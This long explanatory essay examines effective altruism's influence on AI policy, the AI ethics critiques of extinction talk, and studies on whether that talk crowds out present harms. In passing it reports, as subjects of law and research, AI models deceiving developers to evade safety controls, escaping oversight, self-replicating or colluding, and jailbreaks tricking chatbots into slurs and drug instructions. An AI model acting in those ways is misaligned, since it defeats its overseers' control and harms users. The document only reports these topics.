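Governments already had good reasons to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the parts of the texts about them are poor evidence of EA influence. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in American intelligence, and in 2023 they talked to Congress about China, terrorists and stolen models. No one can say whether they proposed the 10^26 threshold as effective altruists or as security officials, and they may not have distinguished between the two roles.

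Loss of control is a better test of the movement's influence, because defence ministries were much less familiar with it. Biden's order covers models that could escape human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", and asks companies about tests for self-replication. SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around safety controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. These ideas came from AI safety research, much of which EA donors had funded. Bengio and Hinton were also warning politicians about loss of control by then, so the issue might have reached these texts without the movement's help, but probably later and in vaguer terms.

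Company lobbying explains some of the outcomes better than EA influence does. By Lazzaro's count, the five largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, on AI and many other subjects. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit. The companies willingly discussed voluntary testing at Bletchley, but most of them opposed SB 1047, which would have bound them. EA-linked groups were good at getting their wording into drafts but had much less success getting strict versions passed into law.

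Events in 2026 come close to a natural experiment, because the Trump administration was hostile to effective altruism. In May it was about to adopt several of Biden's ideas about AI, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta then helped persuade the president not to sign the order.

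Trump later signed an executive order on AI oversight anyway. According to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order includes plans for a cybersecurity clearinghouse and for hiring more technical experts, and officials took care to avoid anything resembling a licence. The administration wanted nothing to do with effective altruists, but it still decided to test advanced models for their hacking abilities, and national security was apparently a sufficient reason. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, objects that the order doesn't explain how agencies will find the staff to do the testing, which is the problem Horizon set out to solve.

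## What do AI ethics researchers object to?

Neither of California's AI safety bills covers discrimination, labour or privacy, and many AI ethics researchers think such harms deserve more of the attention that extinction now gets. They make four complaints, which people on both sides often run together:

- Talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes.
- It serves the interests of AI companies.
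- The ideas behind it descend from eugenics.
- A small, rich and mostly white group is setting priorities for everyone.

Someone who considers the eugenics charge a smear may still dislike a few donors deciding which risks matter.

### The distraction argument

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Her article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published within about a month of FTX's collapse, accused effective altruists of driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. She later explained her anger to Émile Torres in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* A decade earlier, she had thought people who feared superintelligence were ridiculous, but they were on the fringe and she could avoid them. Then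 their money, including hundreds of millions of dollars for Anthropic, started to shape the field, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job".

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru had lost her job. On 31 March, she and three co-authors rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They said it ignored three present harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, though as things that might happen rather than things companies were already doing.

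Besides arguing that attention is limited, they think that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people imagine someone behind the text, so that they trust chatbots too much and blame the machine for harms that its makers caused. If they are right, such talk does damage even when there is time to discuss everything.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other. But they think this becomes impossible once somebody adds up expected value over countless future generations, because no harm to people alive today can then be large enough to matter. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has similarly said that once we are extinct,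 "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Loi and colleagues describe strong longtermism accurately, but most effective altruists don't act as if they believe it. Those in the 2024 survey wanted to give slightly more to people who are alive now or will be soon than to longtermist causes. A person who expects a catastrophe within decades can also prioritize AI without giving any weight to future generations.

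Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations can weaken democracies, that weak democracies cooperate badly, and that countries that can't cooperate may fail to stop an existential threat. If they are right, some AI ethics work also reduces existential risk. They suspect that longtermists neglect this chain of effects because it is harder to model than a machine with the wrong goals, but admit that they would need empirical research to show such a bias.

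Häggström doubts the distraction argument's assumption that people have a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, so that time spent on extinction takes time away from bias. He suggests that alarm about extinction could also get more people to think about AI, and that some of them would go on to worry about bias. He regards this as an empirical question and thinks it is too early for the critics to be certain.

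Häggström had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to ethics work, only to being told that their own work is pernicious. He mostly sympathizes with AI safety, however, so he may hear a more polite version of their views. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton selectively. Hinton told Rolling Stone that superhuman AI was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres left out the second part, as did Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro in November 2026.

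Whether AI could kill everyone is arguably the main disagreement between the two camps, according to Bristow and colleagues in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, nearly all the attention it gets is wasted, but if she is wrong, it would be reckless to stop talking about it. The distraction argument can't settle the disagreement, because anyone who already believes in the danger will say that bias is the distraction.

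Häggström complains that AI ethicists seldom explain why they dismiss the risk. The philosopher Alice Crary gives an explanation in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). She argues that we have no good reason to expect language models to become agents, because an agent must be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But a model can do harm by pursuing the wrong goal without reflecting on it, and companies already sell models that carry out long tasks on their own.

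### Does fear of extinction help AI companies?

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said that the pause letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), which quotes her, notes that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction could help AI companies. It could attract investors by implying that the companies' products will be extremely powerful, attract staff by making the work sound important, and lead governments to write rules that suit the companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats talk of AGI as partly marketing, citing an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Crary compares longtermism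 to the conservation projects that gas companies advertise.

Loi and colleagues make the most persuasive version of this objection, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. They argue that worrying about superintelligence costs a company nothing in the near term, while rules about training data or the treatment of workers would cost it money now. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, no one will survive to be affected by the loss.

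Serious precautions against extinction would also cost AI companies money, however, because a company that pauses training or delays a model to test it loses money straight away. Nor does the record fit well with the charge that companies use fear of extinction to win rules only big firms can meet. Sam Altman did ask the Senate for licences, which would burden a small company more than OpenAI. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models, and much preferred voluntary tests. The evidence supports the narrower charge that talk of extinction suits AI companies as long as they don't have to act on it.

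A danger can be real even if some people profit from the fear of it. Some of the people who warn about extinction have little to gain, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to do it. Some people with large investments in technology want the public to worry less. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen condemned "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Ethan Zuckerman quotes in Prospect. Andreessen apparently thinks the AI ethics and AI safety camps are both bad for business.

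According to Bristow and colleagues, some AI ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that their warnings help AI companies, whether or not the warnings are correct. That seems a small concession, and the warnings probably do help the companies.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper called *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday. Torres, a philosopher who was a longtermist for many years, says they invented the acronym to save space, because someone like Nick Bostrom belonged to so many overlapping movements. It covers seven:

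- Transhumanism is the view that we should use technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, prominent in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses us.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, adds settling space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism is the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky.
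- Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last two letters.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, sets out the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" over generations by controlling who had children.
2. Eugenicists then developed transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who later became president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word in 1957, the date in Globaia's guide to the paper.
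3. By the 1990s genetic engineering and other technologies had raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics and see the bundle as an example.
4. The seven movements share members, donors, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that the future holds either utopia or apocalypse.
5. Their ideas drive the race to build AGI, even among engineers who don't hold them.

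*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, adds that racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. As evidence, Torres cites longtermists who approve of the work of Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ, and a 1980s book in which Peter Singer defended ending the lives of some disabled babies. When Gebru read Ben Goertzel, a Cosmist who helped popularise the term AGI and wanted to create "post-humans", she found the link to eugenics more direct than she had expected.

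The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't show that it is wrong. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that, by Gebru and Torres's reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The eugenicist Francis Galton also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms. Gebru and Torres can answer that they also have evidence of present-day prejudice, and the history they trace is a good reason to look for more. But a longtermist's prejudiced remark, though evidence about that person, has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine.

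The history is also incomplete. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces fears of AI catastrophe to both transhumanism and cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's field, which studied control in machines and animals after the war. Crary argues that effective altruism has roots among people preoccupied with AI. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 blog post, and Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006. She is right that the main longtermist arguments are older than the movement. Her evidence about the movement's origins is weaker, because GiveWell's founders came from a hedge fund and wanted to know which charities worked.

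Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the acronym groups together people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan allows that they share assumptions outsiders would find strange, including that AI will shape the whole future and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But people can share these assumptions without sharing an ideology, and many effective altruists who worry about AI aren't transhumanists. The forum post *Remarks about longtermism* similarly argues that Torres mistakes one techno-utopian strand for longtermism as a whole, though it concedes that some early longtermists emphasized that strand too much.

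Torres replies that doomers and accelerationists want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That may be true of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but this difference leads Yudkowsky to demand a worldwide ban and Andreessen to oppose regulation. Grouping them also makes funding figures hard to interpret. Jaiswal reports the claim that billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to the bundle, and the list of billionaires includes both Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to AI safety.

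The paper also makes a good argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against the job it is meant to do. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test AGI this way because it has no defined job. They want researchers to build systems with a clear purpose instead. Companies can test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but many AI safety researchers would agree that passing those tests doesn't prove a model is safe in every use.

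### Who gets to decide?

The pause letter said that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues agreed, but they didn't want to leave those decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either. They wanted a say for immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output. Emily Bender has suggested that rich people worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked in a speech in Britain during the 2023 AI summit whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs.

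Silva and Oduro looked for signs of this narrowness in published research. They started from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They suspected that the usual definition of AI safety does something similar by calling some people's suffering a catastrophe and other people's bias.

To test this, they had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

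| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Study people directly | 1% | 10.5% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

If safety papers had named Black communities as often as ethics papers did, about 40 of them would have done so. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro told the models to count most work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and offer another measure that avoids the problem. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English called the problem bias. Those filters and training methods are safety measures, so safety researchers can hardly treat the harm as outside their field.

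Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake. Their figures also fit a more mundane explanation, which is that most safety papers don't discuss harm to anyone, including humanity as a whole, in much detail. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Only 28 dealt with controlling AI, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks.

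Safety researchers can fairly answer that extinction would kill people of every race, and Bristow and colleagues point out that people from many demographic groups take the risk seriously. But decisions about how to handle a shared danger may still hurt some people more than others. Slowing AI down might delay a sick person's treatment, and speeding it up might put a translator out of work. Effective altruists have no special authority to make those choices.

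The foundations that fund AI ethics have no more authority than Moskovitz does. Crary wants to keep private money from distorting journalism, politics and education. A strict version of her rule would end the Horizon fellowships in Congress, but it would also threaten much of the research and campaigning that those foundations pay for. The complaint about representation is a good reason to give more people a say, but it isn't evidence that they would choose different priorities.

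### Rules that both camps want

Bristow and colleagues describe how each camp caricatures the other. Ethics researchers supposedly think that AI's problems are social and the excitement about it is hype, while safety researchers supposedly think that the problems are technical and the excitement is justified. Real people mix these views. Some of the hostility comes from bad experiences, such as companies firing ethics researchers who raised concerns, and colleagues mocking people who mentioned rogue AI. Some also comes from ethics conferences where safety researchers bluntly asked people why they dismiss the risk, and those people felt interrogated.

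Häggström thinks the two camps should unite against accelerationists, who want neither camp's precautions. But in a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell joined Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, to argue that AI poses no existential threat. Torres expects that safety researchers, once they think they can control AI, will side with the accelerationists. Häggström sees some support for this in the fact that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI.

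To make an alliance easier, he advises safety researchers to talk less about trillions of future people and more about the danger to everyone alive today. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote two weeks after ChatGPT's release that users could already trick it into producing racist slurs and instructions for making drugs. Alexander argued that companies couldn't control their models, so neither camp was getting what it wanted.

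The camps already agree on a fair amount:

| Rule | Backed in AI ethics by | Backed in AI safety by |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to trace synthetic media, such as watermarks | Gebru and colleagues | The pause letter |
| Developers answer for harm their systems cause | Gebru and colleagues | The pause letter |
| Independent audits | The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | The pause letter, SB 1047 |
| Public disclosure | Gebru and colleagues, for training data and model design | SB 53, for safety plans |
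| No attempt to build AGI for now | Gebru and Torres | Yudkowsky |

AlgorithmWatch also offers something to both sides by developing assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights. These involve comparing risks systematically, as effective altruists like to do, but also asking affected people for their views and stating what the method can't measure.

Wang thinks the word "safety" can help the camps work together because they define it differently. President Biden's executive order used it for everything from civil rights to biological weapons. But Wang warns that a model could satisfy SB 1047 and still discriminate, or satisfy the Blueprint and still cause a disaster. An audit law that served both camps would have to require tests for both discrimination and disaster risk, and somebody would have to decide how to divide the auditors' time between them.

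## Did talk of extinction crowd out concern for present harms?

If the distraction argument is right, the harms AI already causes should get less attention, or less of some other resource, as people talk more about extinction. Both sides argued about this confidently throughout 2023, but they had very little data.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument step by step. In their version, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, and draws companies and politicians towards future systems, all of which distracts from present harms. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that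 extra money could also pay for work on present harms. This leaves the step about hype unproven, which isn't the same as false. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.)

The evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harms comes mostly from studies of the public's worries, scientists' papers and online searches. Researchers know much less about how lawmakers, funders and companies divide their time and money, which is where many critics think the damage happens.

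### The public's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

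Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
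| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as big as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few low p-values by chance.

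Six of the seven changes for immediate harm are positive, although only one of those is statistically significant. If the existential headlines had distracted people, the changes would be negative. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It is the only result that could support the distraction argument, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points in that study is unlikely.

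Participants in all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they took the existential scenarios literally, though a ten-point scale may be too crude to separate severe harm from extinction.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The experiments can't support a much stronger claim, but the blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* says they refute the distraction argument. The post also criticizes Hoes for announcing her result by contrasting real threats with "sci-fi doom". That wording makes it hard to accuse her of wanting to help people who fear extinction.

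The experiments can't settle what happened to politicians or funders, for several reasons:

- Participants read five headlines once. An official may hear the same warning for months, from people she knows and whose advice she needs.
- By February 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that coverage had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected every group, and the experiments couldn't have detected it.
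- A participant can raise her rating of every harm at once. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on hiring algorithms.

The public may also be less concerned about extinction than about other AI risks. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The centre ran the study with campaigning organisations, which had a practical interest in learning what works. But a message that fails to mobilise the public might still influence ministers.

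### Papers on safety and ethics

Research effort is scarcer than concern, since a scientist who spends a year on one problem can't spend it on another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at how many papers each field produces and who writes them together. They worked as follows:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine-learning ones and FAccT.
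2. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831.
3. They had a language model remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.
4. They labelled each remaining paper by its keywords.

The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers matching only safety keywords, 2,959 matching only ethics keywords, and 609 matching both. Safety research had not replaced ethics research at these conferences.

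But the even split depends partly on which keywords define each field, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that different definitions could change the figures. Their safety keywords include "interpretability", "AI robustness" and even "testing", so they count many papers that have little to do with extinction.

The keyword lists also let in many unrelated papers. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly caught 41% of the unrelated papers and the ethics list caught 56%. The language model corrected most of these errors, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with 91% and 94% of them. But the model was used only to remove irrelevant papers, and the labels "safety" and "ethics" still came from the keywords.

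The table shows Roytburg and Miller's combined yearly totals for both fields. The last column comes from a separate count, posted on the EA Forum in 2026, made by running a language model over the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a narrower definition of safety, centred on the most advanced models and on AI with the wrong goals.

| Year | Safety and ethics papers, twelve conferences | Safety papers, narrower definition, three conferences |
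|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | 26 |
| 2021 | 667 | 31 |
| 2022 | 938 | 48 |
| 2023 | 1,181 | 101 |
| 2024 | 1,871 | 370 |
| 2025 | 1,275 (two large conferences missing) | 744 |

Roytburg and Miller's combined total for safety and ethics grew by 31% in 2021, 41% in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, but it doesn't show how much of the 2024 growth was in ethics. By the narrower count, safety grew very fast after 2023, reaching 8.3% of accepted papers at the 2026 conferences held so far. But the total number of accepted papers also grew, from 3,669 in 2020 to 12,249 in 2025. Safety could therefore expand without displacing other work, and more than nine-tenths of accepted papers were still about other subjects.

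EA donors didn't pay for most of this growth either, as far as acknowledgments show. A search of the papers in the narrower count for known safety organisations and funders, including the big AI companies, found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers over the whole period, far more than any other philanthropic funder but only about one in twenty. The search probably missed some links because it covered only parts of the papers.

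Both counts leave out preprints, the papers that researchers post online before or instead of peer review. Roytburg and Miller excluded them to avoid including unreviewed work or counting the same paper twice. That is sensible, but a lot of safety research, especially the research most concerned with extinction, appears only as preprints and forum posts. The true balance therefore leans further towards safety than their figures show.

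### How separate are the two camps?

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. To measure it, Roytburg and Miller drew a network in which a line joins any two researchers who have written a paper together. They then worked out

homophily = (lines that join two people in the same camp) ÷ (all lines).

Collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics 83.1% of the time, much more than expected by chance. The analysis included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, because a network full of one-time authors would have had too few connections to study.

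The camps look less separate on some of Roytburg and Miller's other measures. About half of those 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields across their papers. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of randomly chosen pairs with one researcher from each camp, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

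Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship generally works, with a few prolific people linking everyone else.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the quarrel over distraction helps to explain why the camps rarely work together. That may be so, but separate departments, conferences and funders would keep them apart even without a quarrel. Nor is a gap between two groups evidence that one has taken from the other. If safety had drawn talent away from ethics, we would expect to find many authors who switched from fairness to alignment. Roytburg and Miller didn't look for such authors, but someone else could, because their data are public.

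Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other but don't write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of papers instead. They took 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of them read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

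They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, though often for different reasons. Five of them show the pattern:

| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | People can't understand or challenge a decision | Developers can't monitor or control the model |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Tests miss unfair results | Tests misjudge what a model can do |
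| Weak governance | Nobody is liable for harm | Systems aren't robust throughout their use |
| Data that differ from the training data | A fair model becomes unfair | A reliable model starts to fail |
| Malicious use | Deepfakes and impersonation | Jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules |

The other two shared concerns are a lack of openness about training data and confusion about what a system is meant to do. Each field also has its own concerns. Involving the people a system affects in its design is common in ethics papers but very rare in safety papers. Research on machines that improve themselves or collude with each other appears mostly in safety papers.

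Where the problems overlap, a new safety paper can also help ethics research. A better way of seeing inside a model, for example, might reveal both a hidden goal and a racial bias. But it won't always help. Someone who is refused a loan needs a reason she can act on, which a diagram of the model's internal circuits doesn't give her.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the wording of the papers year by year. The two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. If talk of extinction were drawing ethics researchers away from their subject, we might expect ethics papers to move towards safety papers instead. This is only a hint, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that chatbots may be making everyone's prose more alike. They also chose not to study funding or the communities themselves, which they acknowledge may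 be the main causes of the conflict.

### Research inside AI companies

The best evidence for crowding out is the change in what AI companies research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared the work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, including bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

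Critics predicted this pattern, and it appears at the organisations with the most control over AI. It is harder to say why it happened. According to the publisher's summary of Strauss and colleagues' paper, "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence", but these are two very different causes. Alignment training also makes a chatbot easier to sell, while research on how the product misleads or harms customers could embarrass the company or help people sue it.

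Comparing the companies might show whether commerce or concern about extinction caused the shift in their research. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed the extinction statement, so if Meta's research shifted as much as Anthropic's did, commerce is the more likely cause.

### Searches, followers and news

In late 2023 a writer on the EA Forum examined whether interest in present harms had fallen as interest in extinction rose that spring. The writer, who worked in AI governance, said they felt closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. The analysis used five indicators: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants to ethics organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism.

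The search data are the most detailed. The writer assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and other AI topics, and tried to remove its influence. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. The middle column shows the estimated change in searches for each topic when interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation, with the 95% range in brackets. The last column compares searches after the spring of 2023 with those in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

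| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 (−0.04 to 0.37) | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |

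The writer concluded that interest in extinction hadn't reduced interest in present harms, with the possible exception of copyright. This conclusion is slightly too generous, because the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative and its range excludes zero. Both effects are small, and searches for both topics rose anyway. The writer admitted that the statistical model was unrealistic. It assumes that only general interest in AI affects searches for two topics at once, but a single Senate hearing could easily affect both.

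Prominent ethics researchers also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after that spring as before it. Emily Bender's and Meredith Whittaker's follower counts jumped. But many journalists were quoting them as critics of the extinction warnings, so some of the new followers may have been interested in that argument rather than in bias or surveillance.

The other indicators provide less evidence. Ethics organisations were still winning grants in August 2023, and Biden's executive order covered many present harms. The writer counted Britain's summit as some evidence that talk of extinction did crowd out present harms, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The writer also drew a comparison with environmentalism, asking whether fear of climate catastrophe had distracted people from air pollution, but reached no firm answer.

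This evidence covers less than a year, and public interest in extinction had already fallen back by the time of the analysis, so it tests the effect of a brief surge rather than years of competition for attention. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a later study independent of the EA Forum writer, points the same way. It compares news stories with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from academic papers, and finds that journalists put more weight on tangible harms to society. Misuse ranked second in the news and third in the academic papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. The study is a snapshot, so it can't show whether journalists would have written even more about such harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

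### Which versions of the claim survive?

The evidence is clearest that ordinary people still care about bias and jobs after reading about extinction. There is weaker evidence that the warnings of 2023 did not draw public interest away from AI ethics. Safety also does not seem to have replaced ethics at research conferences, although ethics might have grown faster without it.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms remains mostly untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers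 have already documented.

Some cases fit this worry, such as California's two safety bills, which do not mention discrimination, and the decision that Britain's AI Security Institute would not work on bias. But the institute's new name suggests that the British government cared more about national security than about extinction. EA donors' large grants for AI safety also do not show by themselves that ethics researchers lost funding.

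Most of the evidence is also hard to interpret because ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. Work on present harms could have grown every year and still have grown more slowly than it would have without the talk of extinction. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know which hearings a committee dropped to make room for others, which proposals a foundation turned down, and where a company moved its staff when it closed an ethics team. Committees publish their schedules, but foundations rarely publish rejected proposals, and companies keep most of their staffing records private.

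## Why did the Trump administration attack effective altruism?

AI ethics researchers think effective altruists want the wrong rules for AI, while accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, think effective altruists want too many rules. In 2023 accelerationists were mainly programmers and investors, but by 2025 people who agreed with much of accelerationism were running American AI policy.

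### The case for going faster

Some supporters called themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. White (2023), in *Effective obfuscation*, writes that the phrase began to reach the mainstream after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. She points out that both movements claim to improve humanity's fate, and that either label makes it easy to pose as a deep-thinking do-gooder.

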